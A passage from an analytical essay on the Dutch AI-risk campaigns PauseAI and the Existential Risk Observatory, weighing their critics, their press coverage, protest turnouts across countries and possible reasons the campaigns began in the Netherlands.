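His main fear was better founded. He told van Heezik that he preferred to speak of "catastrophic risks", and that he worried most about criminals using AI to hack systems on which supplies of food and other goods depend. This would require only an AI better than a good hacker at finding security flaws, not a superintelligence. By 2026, AI systems had become good enough at this to make the fear realistic. A digital rights organisation could also easily take up this issue.

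Dobbe's last objection is to alignment as a remedy. He doubts that it can build safety into an AI system, because safety depends on how and where people use the system. He said there is no safe atomic bomb, and not even a safe hammer. Engineers who study the safety of whole systems have long known this, and he accuses the existential risk movement of pushing their knowledge aside. He wants independent teams from many disciplines to study all kinds of AI risk, without relying on computer scientists with ties to the industry.

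This is a good objection to PauseAI's hope for "provably safe" AI, since a proof about a model can't cover everything people will connect the model to. But Barten distrusts alignment too. His treaty relies on public auditors and inspections of data centres, which should appeal to someone with Dobbe's views. The comparison to a hammer, which is harmless until someone uses it, also leaves out the campaigners' main fear. Barten worries about systems that pursue goals without anyone using them.

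### Effective altruism in the Dutch press

The campaigners also had to deal with effective altruism's reputation. By mid-2023, *NRC*, *Vrij Nederland* and *Jacobin Nederland* had all published critical articles about the movement, and the board of EA Netherlands had replied to the one in *NRC*. Other coverage was friendly, including a cover story in a major weekly and a 12-page feature in a newspaper supplement.

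In his feature, Van Heezik connects the criticism of effective altruism to the campaigns on AI. He describes the movement as a philanthropic club of Silicon Valley billionaires and names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried as well-known members. Bankman-Fried certainly belonged. Thiel is a strange choice. Müller and Spielkamp cite him as someone who thinks technology is stagnating and warns against a world government that would hold back innovation, which would make him a poor ally for people who want a global treaty on AI. In the Netherlands, most members are ordinary professionals.

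Several of the feature's claims about founders are wrong:

| Claim in *De Groene Amsterdammer* | Correction |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk co-founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 | Nick Bostrom founded it; money from Musk arrived about ten years later |
| It was a private institute, merely affiliated with Oxford | It was part of the university until it closed in 2024 |
| Roel Dobbe and Timnit Gebru co-founded the AI Now Institute | Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker did; Dobbe worked there, and Gebru founded a different institute, DAIR |
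| Jaan Tallinn is Finnish and co-founded the Existential Risk Observatory | He is Estonian; Barten founded the Observatory, and Tallinn funded it later |

Three of these mistakes make the billionaires look more important than they were, by presenting donors as founders or a university department as a private project. A reader could easily conclude that Musk and Tallinn had set up the movement's institutions and then recruited people like Barten to speak for them.

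Van Heezik is right that rich donors paid for much of the research that influenced the Dutch campaigners. He also points out a conflict of interest. Tallinn owns part of Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as the safe alternative to OpenAI, and he could profit if the public worries more about safety. But a limit at the level of GPT-4 would have restricted Anthropic as much as its rivals, so funding the Observatory would have been an odd way to protect those shares. Van Heezik himself says the money doesn't prove a conspiracy.

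### Contact in 2025 and 2026

The campaigners and the digital rights groups still worked separately in 2025 and 2026. Neither Bits of Freedom nor Waag seems to have taken part in a joint letter or event with either campaign. Stikker kept her focus on the companies. In June 2025 she discussed Altman's biography on national radio. Waag's *Marleen Stikker talks AI on NPO Radio 1* gives the topic as the ideology behind AI development and what it means for one person to have so much power. By the following week, 44 chief executives had asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act by two years. Stikker (2025), in *By regulating AI we can prevent harm*, defended regulation in a newspaper debate with one of them. Barten and Meindertsma also want binding rules for these companies, so this would have been an easy cause to share.

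AlgorithmWatch's paper from September 2025 helps explain why sharing a cause is hard. In it, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a method of comparing risks. If someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result will outweigh any harm to people today, so discrimination can never come first, however bad it gets. They also object to treating experts' guesses as measured frequencies, and to a debate about how to control superintelligence that assumes somebody will build it.

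The first objection is strong against effective altruists who count all future generations. It matters less for someone like Meindertsma, who expects the danger within his own lifetime and can make his case without counting people who aren't yet born. On the last point, PauseAI agrees with AlgorithmWatch. Müller and Spielkamp want citizens to ask which AI systems they want at all, and PauseAI answers that nobody should build a superintelligence until it is safe.

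Müller and Spielkamp also describe a route to catastrophe that the campaigners tend to neglect. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, and weak democracies may then fail to cooperate against any global threat, including AI. Barten's treaty would need governments that can negotiate and keep their promises. If Müller and Spielkamp are right, Bits of Freedom's work also makes such a treaty more likely.

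Official advisers have begun to mention both kinds of danger. In a report on foreign policy, the Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (2025), which advises the Dutch government on international affairs, notes that some experts portray AI as an existential danger to humanity, but the report is about the threat to democracy and the rule of law. In 2026, over fifty professors and AI experts called for a national AI council. The signatories listed by VU Amsterdam include Frank van Harmelen, a professor of artificial intelligence, and Tamara Thuis, who works on AI ethics and governance. A council could give Dobbe and Barten a reason to meet, if the government sets one up and invites them both.

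## Why did so visible a campaign start in the Netherlands?

The Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI began about two years apart in the Netherlands, which has roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's people. It is only partly true that the country has an unusual amount of campaigning on AI, and explanations specific to the Netherlands, such as its political culture or its many effective altruists, depend on that assumption.

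### Is there more campaigning than elsewhere?

Joep Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI's first protest was the one in Brussels on 23 May 2023. PauseAI's list of past protests has two earlier ones, outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Perhaps Meindertsma meant the first protest he organised himself. The London protest was even smaller than the one in Brussels. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that Alistair Stewart organised the first British protest and only Joseph Miller showed up. None of the three protests took place in the Netherlands.

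The list runs to February 2024 and has 15 entries. Seven are for Britain, four for the United States, and one each for Belgium, Australia and the Netherlands. The last is an international day of protest in October 2023. PauseAI (2023) planned protests that day in seven cities, including The Hague, Copenhagen and London, but none in Germany or Sweden. So Dutch supporters protested at home about twice in PauseAI's first nine months, and British supporters about eight times. PauseAI was holding protests in several countries almost from its first week, although it describes itself as having grown from a "single-country initiative".

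The largest protests have also been abroad. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and other groups marched past the London offices of several AI companies. PauseAI's press release (2026) puts the turnout at more than 300, while a list of posts it had online in March puts it at around 500. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because Miller's later review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, also gives around 300, and a campaigner looking for donors has no reason to understate a turnout. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer remembered marching with "thousands of other people", which is hard to believe when the organisers claimed at most 500.

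That march is no longer the record. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026, which PauseAI called its largest so far. Mills doesn't say where it was held. In early December, several hundred people demonstrated on a square in Stockholm for a pause in AI development, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of reports by the news service Omni and others.

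| Country | Population (millions) | Main campaign groups | Largest protest with a known place and turnout | Protesters per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 18 | Existential Risk Observatory, PauseAI | about 25, Amsterdam, December 2025 | 1.4 |
| Britain | 69 | ControlAI, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | about 300, London, February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Germany | 84 | PauseAI Germany | – | – |
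| Denmark | 6 | None of similar size known | – | – |
| Sweden | 10.6 | PauseAI Sverige | several hundred, Stockholm, December 2026 | 28, if 300 came |

The comparison with Sweden is a little unfair, because the Stockholm protest took place a year after the Amsterdam one and the movement was growing quickly. Miller estimates that turnout at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a Dutch protest of 25 people would have grown to about 80 in a year. That is still far fewer than attended the Stockholm protest, although Sweden has little more than half the population of the Netherlands.

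Visible campaigning has been slower to start in Germany. PauseAI held a rally in Berlin in September 2026, and Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) calls it one of the first in the country. The article's headline is about why fear of AI drives so few people onto the streets. German campaigners have had more success with professors, about 150 of whom signed a petition organised by PauseAI's German chapter.

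The Netherlands stands out for how early its campaigns began. When Otto Barten founded the Observatory in 2021, he knew of no other organisation that specialised in bringing existential risk into public debate. Britain has since overtaken it. ControlAI, which has about ten times PauseAI's budget, is based in London. Nobody seems to have counted press articles across the five countries, but *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Independent* and *MIT Technology Review* covered the London march, and there is no sign of similar coverage of the Amsterdam march.

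The Dutch don't protest about AI more than their neighbours, so the question is why two people in one small country founded campaigns so early, and why people abroad noticed them.

### Parliament, consultation and protest

Dutch politics looks favourable to new causes. The 150 seats in the lower house are divided among parties in proportion to their share of the national vote, so a party needs only about 0.67 per cent to win one. The Party for the Animals first entered the house this way in 2006. Governments routinely consult employers, unions and other interest groups before making decisions, and the authorities tolerate a good deal of protest.

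British campaigners seem to have found allies in parliament more easily than the Dutch, although British candidates have to win a whole constituency and the Netherlands has proportional representation. Besides collecting politicians' signatures, PauseAI UK proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety that took place in December 2025. It sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. It also showed a documentary about SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill, in parliament. Neither Dutch campaign has announced anything comparable in The Hague. Germany, Denmark and Sweden also have proportional representation, so it could not explain why the campaigns began in the Netherlands rather than in one of those countries.

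Consultation fits the Dutch campaigns better. In *New Social Movements in Western Europe* (1995), Hanspeter Kriesi, Ruud Koopmans and colleagues used newspaper reports to compare protest in the Netherlands, Germany, France and Switzerland between 1975 and 1989. They argued that Dutch authorities tended to draw challengers in informally, by listening to them and sometimes subsidising them, which encouraged large professional organisations with moderate tactics. Herbert Kitschelt had found a similar pattern among movements against nuclear power in 1986. Opponents in Sweden and the United States, where the political system was more open to them, relied more on lobbying and elections than those in France and West Germany.

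The Observatory behaves much as this research would suggest. It writes opinion articles, invites politicians to debates and proposes a treaty that sceptics could sign. The government answered the 2023 petition within four weeks, which also fits a country where officials are used to replying to interest groups. PauseAI fits less well, since it started with volunteers and no subsidy. An open political system also affects how people campaign more than what they campaign about. Kitschelt described Sweden as open too, but no Swedish campaign on AI is known from 2021.

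The Dutch are willing to demonstrate. In 1983 about 550,000 people marched in The Hague against American cruise missiles. The historian Walter Laqueur had already coined "Hollanditis" for what he saw as a Dutch disease of anti-nuclear protest that might infect the rest of Europe. Forty years later, four days after PauseAI's protest in Brussels, the police detained more than 1,500 climate activists who were blocking a motorway in The Hague. But the AI campaigners drew only 25 people in Amsterdam, which suggests that Dutch tolerance of protest does not explain why their campaign started in the Netherlands.

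The peace movement had the support of established organisations, which the AI campaigners lack. Dutch churches helped organise the marches of the 1980s, whereas Bits of Freedom and Waag would not sign the 2023 petition. PauseAI did find partners in London. Pull the Plug, which campaigns against harm from current AI products, supplied as many marchers there in February 2026 as PauseAI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the crowd that they did not agree on everything and had come with different concerns, such as safety, labour and art.

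This coalition explains much of the difference in turnout. If half of the 300 marchers came through PauseAI, the group brought out about 2.2 people per million inhabitants in Britain, compared with 1.4 in the Netherlands. Turnouts this small can vary with the weather. The Dutch campaigners are therefore not clearly worse at mobilising their own supporters, but no other groups bring supporters to their protests.

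Political culture could also have contributed by shaping the founders. Barten had been active in Extinction Rebellion before he turned to AI, and Meindertsma had built software to involve citizens in politics. A country with a lively protest movement and an interest in citizen participation probably produces more people like them. But Britain has such people too, and Extinction Rebellion began there. On 5 December 2026, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people to Downing Street. The march also opposed the energy use of data centres, which is a more natural subject for climate activists than extinction by AI.

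### Were Dutch newspapers easier to get into?

Barten attributed his own start in the Netherlands to his contacts. The Observatory placed two opinion articles in national newspapers within eight months of its founding.

However, the organisers at the national forum in 2023 complained that the media treated catastrophic risk as taboo. The media could do so and still publish opinion pieces about it. An opinion page needs new contributions every day and can print a view its editors find strange, as long as the writer signs it. A news editor who runs the same claim on the front page has to stand behind it, or at least explain why it is news. Barten's method, with an academic as co-signatory, suited opinion pages.

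Barten's success doesn't show that the Dutch press was especially open. Most people have more contacts in their own country than abroad, so a Danish founder would probably have started with Danish newspapers. Barten's contacts help to explain why he began with Dutch newspapers, but not why the campaign's founder was Dutch. The Observatory counted only nine articles on existential risk in the national print media in 2021, including its own two, which doesn't suggest that editors were eager for the subject.

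PauseAI depended even less on Dutch newspapers. Before the Brussels protest, Meindertsma contacted a journalist and said it would probably be the first protest against AI in the world. Two people had protested outside DeepMind a few days earlier. He told Greenberg that he and the journalist then talked about AI safety for half an hour, and an article appeared in *Politico*. It was a good pitch, but PauseAI could not use it again for later protests.

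*Politico* was a particularly useful place to start because people in every European capital read it. The campaigners' articles in *TIME* reached readers outside Europe as well. In June 2023, someone in Melbourne organised a protest within four weeks of the one in Brussels. That would have been unlikely if only Dutch newspapers had written about PauseAI, and its first few hundred members would probably have been Dutch.

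English-language coverage also affects which campaigns people abroad know about. If a Danish group had published three articles in Copenhagen newspapers in 2021 and then run out of money, hardly anyone outside Denmark would have heard of it. The Dutch campaigns are visible partly because the campaigners chose to speak English, so anyone who reads only English sources will tend to overestimate how exceptional the Netherlands was.

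Later coverage did not always mention the campaign's Dutch origin. In May 2024, PauseAI organised protests in 13 countries, which *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) covered for *TIME*. The summary under the headline names the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway, but not the Netherlands. Readers who first learned of PauseAI from that summary might well have taken it for an American or British organisation.

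### Do more effective altruists mean more campaigners?

EA Netherlands estimates that there are 750 active members, about 42 per million inhabitants. "Active member" is the organisation's own category, so comparing this figure with one from another country is risky.

The movement's international survey, a rougher basis for comparison, found that 5.8 per cent of respondents were Dutch. To have as many respondents per head, Britain would need about 22 per cent of the total, Germany about 27 per cent and the United States 110 per cent. The American figure is impossible, so the Dutch community is certainly denser than the American one on this measure. It is probably denser than the German one too, because Dutch people also take far more giving pledges per head than Germans. Britain is much closer to the Netherlands in pledges per head.

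Small countries are harder to rank. Denmark would match the Dutch rate with only 1.9 per cent of respondents, and Sweden with 3.4 per cent. Either country could reach that share without being among the four largest national groups. The Netherlands therefore ranks high, but it may not be first even in northern Europe.

The density of the Dutch community fits quite well with the founding of two campaigns in the Netherlands, but it doesn't fit most of the details. Neither founder is known to have come through a Dutch effective altruism group. The Observatory also started before EA Netherlands hired staff and began to grow quickly. Even if everyone at the Amsterdam protest in December 2025 had been an effective altruist, they would have made up only 3 per cent of the 750 people in the Dutch community.

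Once the campaigns existed, the networks helped them with some money, speakers and a place to meet. The same happens in other countries. In Germany, for instance, PauseAI looks for people to lead new local groups partly among effective altruists and in the AI safety community. This can help a campaign spread to other cities, but someone has to start the campaign first.

For protests, the number of interested people in one city probably matters more than the number per million in the whole country. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller writes that London has more PauseAI members than any other city. It also has hundreds of AI safety researchers, the headquarters of Google DeepMind and the second-largest offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. A London campaigner can therefore find both colleagues and a company to protest against nearby. Miller was asking for money for a British organisation and naturally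 stressed what was special about Britain, but the companies do have offices in London, and crowds have protested outside them.

A large fraction of Miller's members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning before they joined. If PauseAI mostly recruits people who have only just become worried about AI, its size in a country will depend more on the latest AI news than on the existing network of effective altruists.

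### Near Brussels and fluent in English

Meindertsma could get from Utrecht to Brussels by train in under three hours. That made it practical for a handful of volunteers to protest at Microsoft's lobbying office, close to the institutions then negotiating the AI Act. Brussels also had international journalists who covered technology policy. The trip from Stockholm or Copenhagen would have required a flight or a very long train journey.

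Utrecht's closeness to Brussels can't have been essential, since people in London were able to run PauseAI's largest event in Brussels. People in Cologne and Lille are about as close to Brussels, and Belgians are closer still, yet PauseAI did not get a Belgian chapter until 2026, after about 80 volunteers from 15 countries had met in Brussels for a training weekend. One of them, Didier Coeurnelle, had proposed and funded the meeting after attending an earlier one in London. The British chapter's staff did much of the work, including a conference in the European Parliament where Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's main authors, discussed the law's weaknesses.

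The presence of the chip-machine maker ASML seems unlikely to explain why the campaign started in the Netherlands. ASML has its headquarters in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven, but PauseAI seems not to have organised a protest about the company's customers until December 2025, and it held that protest in Amsterdam. The campaign had begun by targeting Microsoft in Belgium.

Language is a more convincing explanation for what happened next. The Netherlands regularly ranks first among non-English-speaking countries in the EF English Proficiency Index, compiled by a language-school company, with Denmark and Sweden usually close behind. Meindertsma ran PauseAI in English from the start, so a software engineer in London or San Francisco could join the chat group on the first day and organise a protest that week. An equally determined founder who wrote only in Italian would have had a national group and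 needed partners abroad to copy it.

Good English helps explain why a campaign from Utrecht became international so quickly, but not why it began there rather than in Copenhagen. Working in English may also have weakened PauseAI at home. If volunteers and donors can come from anywhere, and the important AI companies are in London and San Francisco, an organiser in Utrecht has little reason to spend evenings building a local group.

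### What if Meindertsma had stayed at work?

PauseAI began when many people were ready for something like it. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter for a pause eight days later. In May, Sam Altman toured Europe, and Meindertsma told the journalist that the protesters would be where Altman was due to speak. People protested against AI in London, San Francisco and Brussels within five days of one another. On the sixth day, people protested at University College London, in an event that PauseAI lists as "not officially PauseAI".

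PauseAI's chat group connected some of the organisers, so these protests were not all independent. But they show that Meindertsma was far from the only person willing to protest outside an office that month. If he had stayed at his software company, Stewart and Miller might have founded a campaign in London, or someone in San Francisco might have. It might have had a different name and grown more slowly without Meindertsma's work, but there would probably still have been an international campaign for a pause by the end of 2023.

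Benjamin Schmidt, a German, might have founded the campaign if GPT-4 had affected him as AlphaFold 3 later did. According to Walsroder Zeitung, he first thought about superintelligence as a computer science student, ten or twelve years before the Berlin rally. He expected it to take at least 50 years and assumed that somebody else would deal with it. In about 2024, while working with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, he decided that the danger was close and gave up his doctorate to campaign. Meindertsma had also treated AI as someone else's problem for years, and he left his work after a new model frightened him.

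If the campaign had started in Germany, people could plausibly explain that by its powerful movement against nuclear energy, its concern for privacy and its proportional representation. A start in Britain would be even easier to explain, given DeepMind, Oxford's philosophers and the summit at Bletchley Park. Since similar explanations are available for all three countries, they are not strong evidence about any of them.

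ChatGPT and the open letter came too late to explain the Observatory, so it needs a separate explanation. Barten first turned to AI after hearing a lecture in London. Many people heard similar lectures in the 2010s, but very few of them started an organisation, and it would be hard to predict which ones would based on the country they lived in.

Events in autumn 2026 show that national differences may matter little when the news is alarming enough. On the weekend before the Berlin rally, the heads of large AI companies warned about superintelligence. In the same month, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of extinction by 2030, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK, according to Foot. Miller said the group had grown steadily for three years and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". By December, within three months of the news, people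 had protested in Berlin, London and Stockholm, in three countries with different voting systems, newspapers and traditions of protest. PauseAI began in the Netherlands, but its Dutch chapter seems to have organised nothing.

### How much can two cases prove?

The explanations account for different things, so their order depends on the question. For why the campaigns began where they did, a reasonable order is:

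1. **Chance.** Two people decided to act, and each had enough money or flexibility to leave other work.
2. **Dense networks.** They can't explain how either founder became interested, but the Dutch community's size made help easier to find.
3. **Access to the press.** It gave Barten a reason to begin at home.
4. **Nearness to Brussels.** It affected where PauseAI protested more than where it began.
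5. **Political culture.** It may have shaped the founders and the Observatory's methods, but Germany, Denmark and Sweden share most of it.

The most important reasons the campaigns became visible were the use of English and the willingness of journalists at *Politico* and *TIME* to write about the campaigners or publish their articles. Brussels was the second most important factor. Dutch political culture again mattered least, because most of the attention came from outside the country.

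The first possible explanation is chance, because two campaigns are little evidence of a pattern. Suppose that ten organisations worldwide could have counted as early campaigns on AI risk, and that each had a 5.8 per cent chance of being Dutch, equal to the Dutch share of respondents to the effective altruism survey. The probability that at least two of the ten would be Dutch is then about 11 per cent, which is low but not low enough to rule out coincidence.

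If something about the Netherlands doubled each organisation's chance of starting there, the probability of at least two Dutch campaigns would rise to about 33 per cent, roughly three times what it would be without that advantage. The two campaigns are therefore some evidence of an advantage, but someone who began by thinking it unlikely should still doubt it. We also can't identify the advantage from this calculation, since political culture, contacts or networks could each have doubled the chance.

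The figure of ten organisations is a guess. With 20, the probability that at least two would be Dutch is about 32 per cent, even if the Netherlands had no advantage. The calculation also treats the founders' decisions as unrelated. Meindertsma may have read one of the Observatory's articles before he founded PauseAI, and seeing that another Dutchman had started a campaign could have encouraged him. If so, the second founding partly followed from the first, and together they are weaker evidence for a national cause than two independent foundings would be.

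Choosing the country after seeing where the campaigns began also introduces bias. About 30 per cent of people in the European Union live in countries no larger than the Netherlands, which has 4 per cent of the Union's population. A start in some country of that size or smaller was therefore less unlikely than the 4 per cent figure suggests. If PauseAI had begun in Denmark, Portugal or Estonia, its origin would have seemed just as surprising, and somebody would have looked for a national explanation there too.
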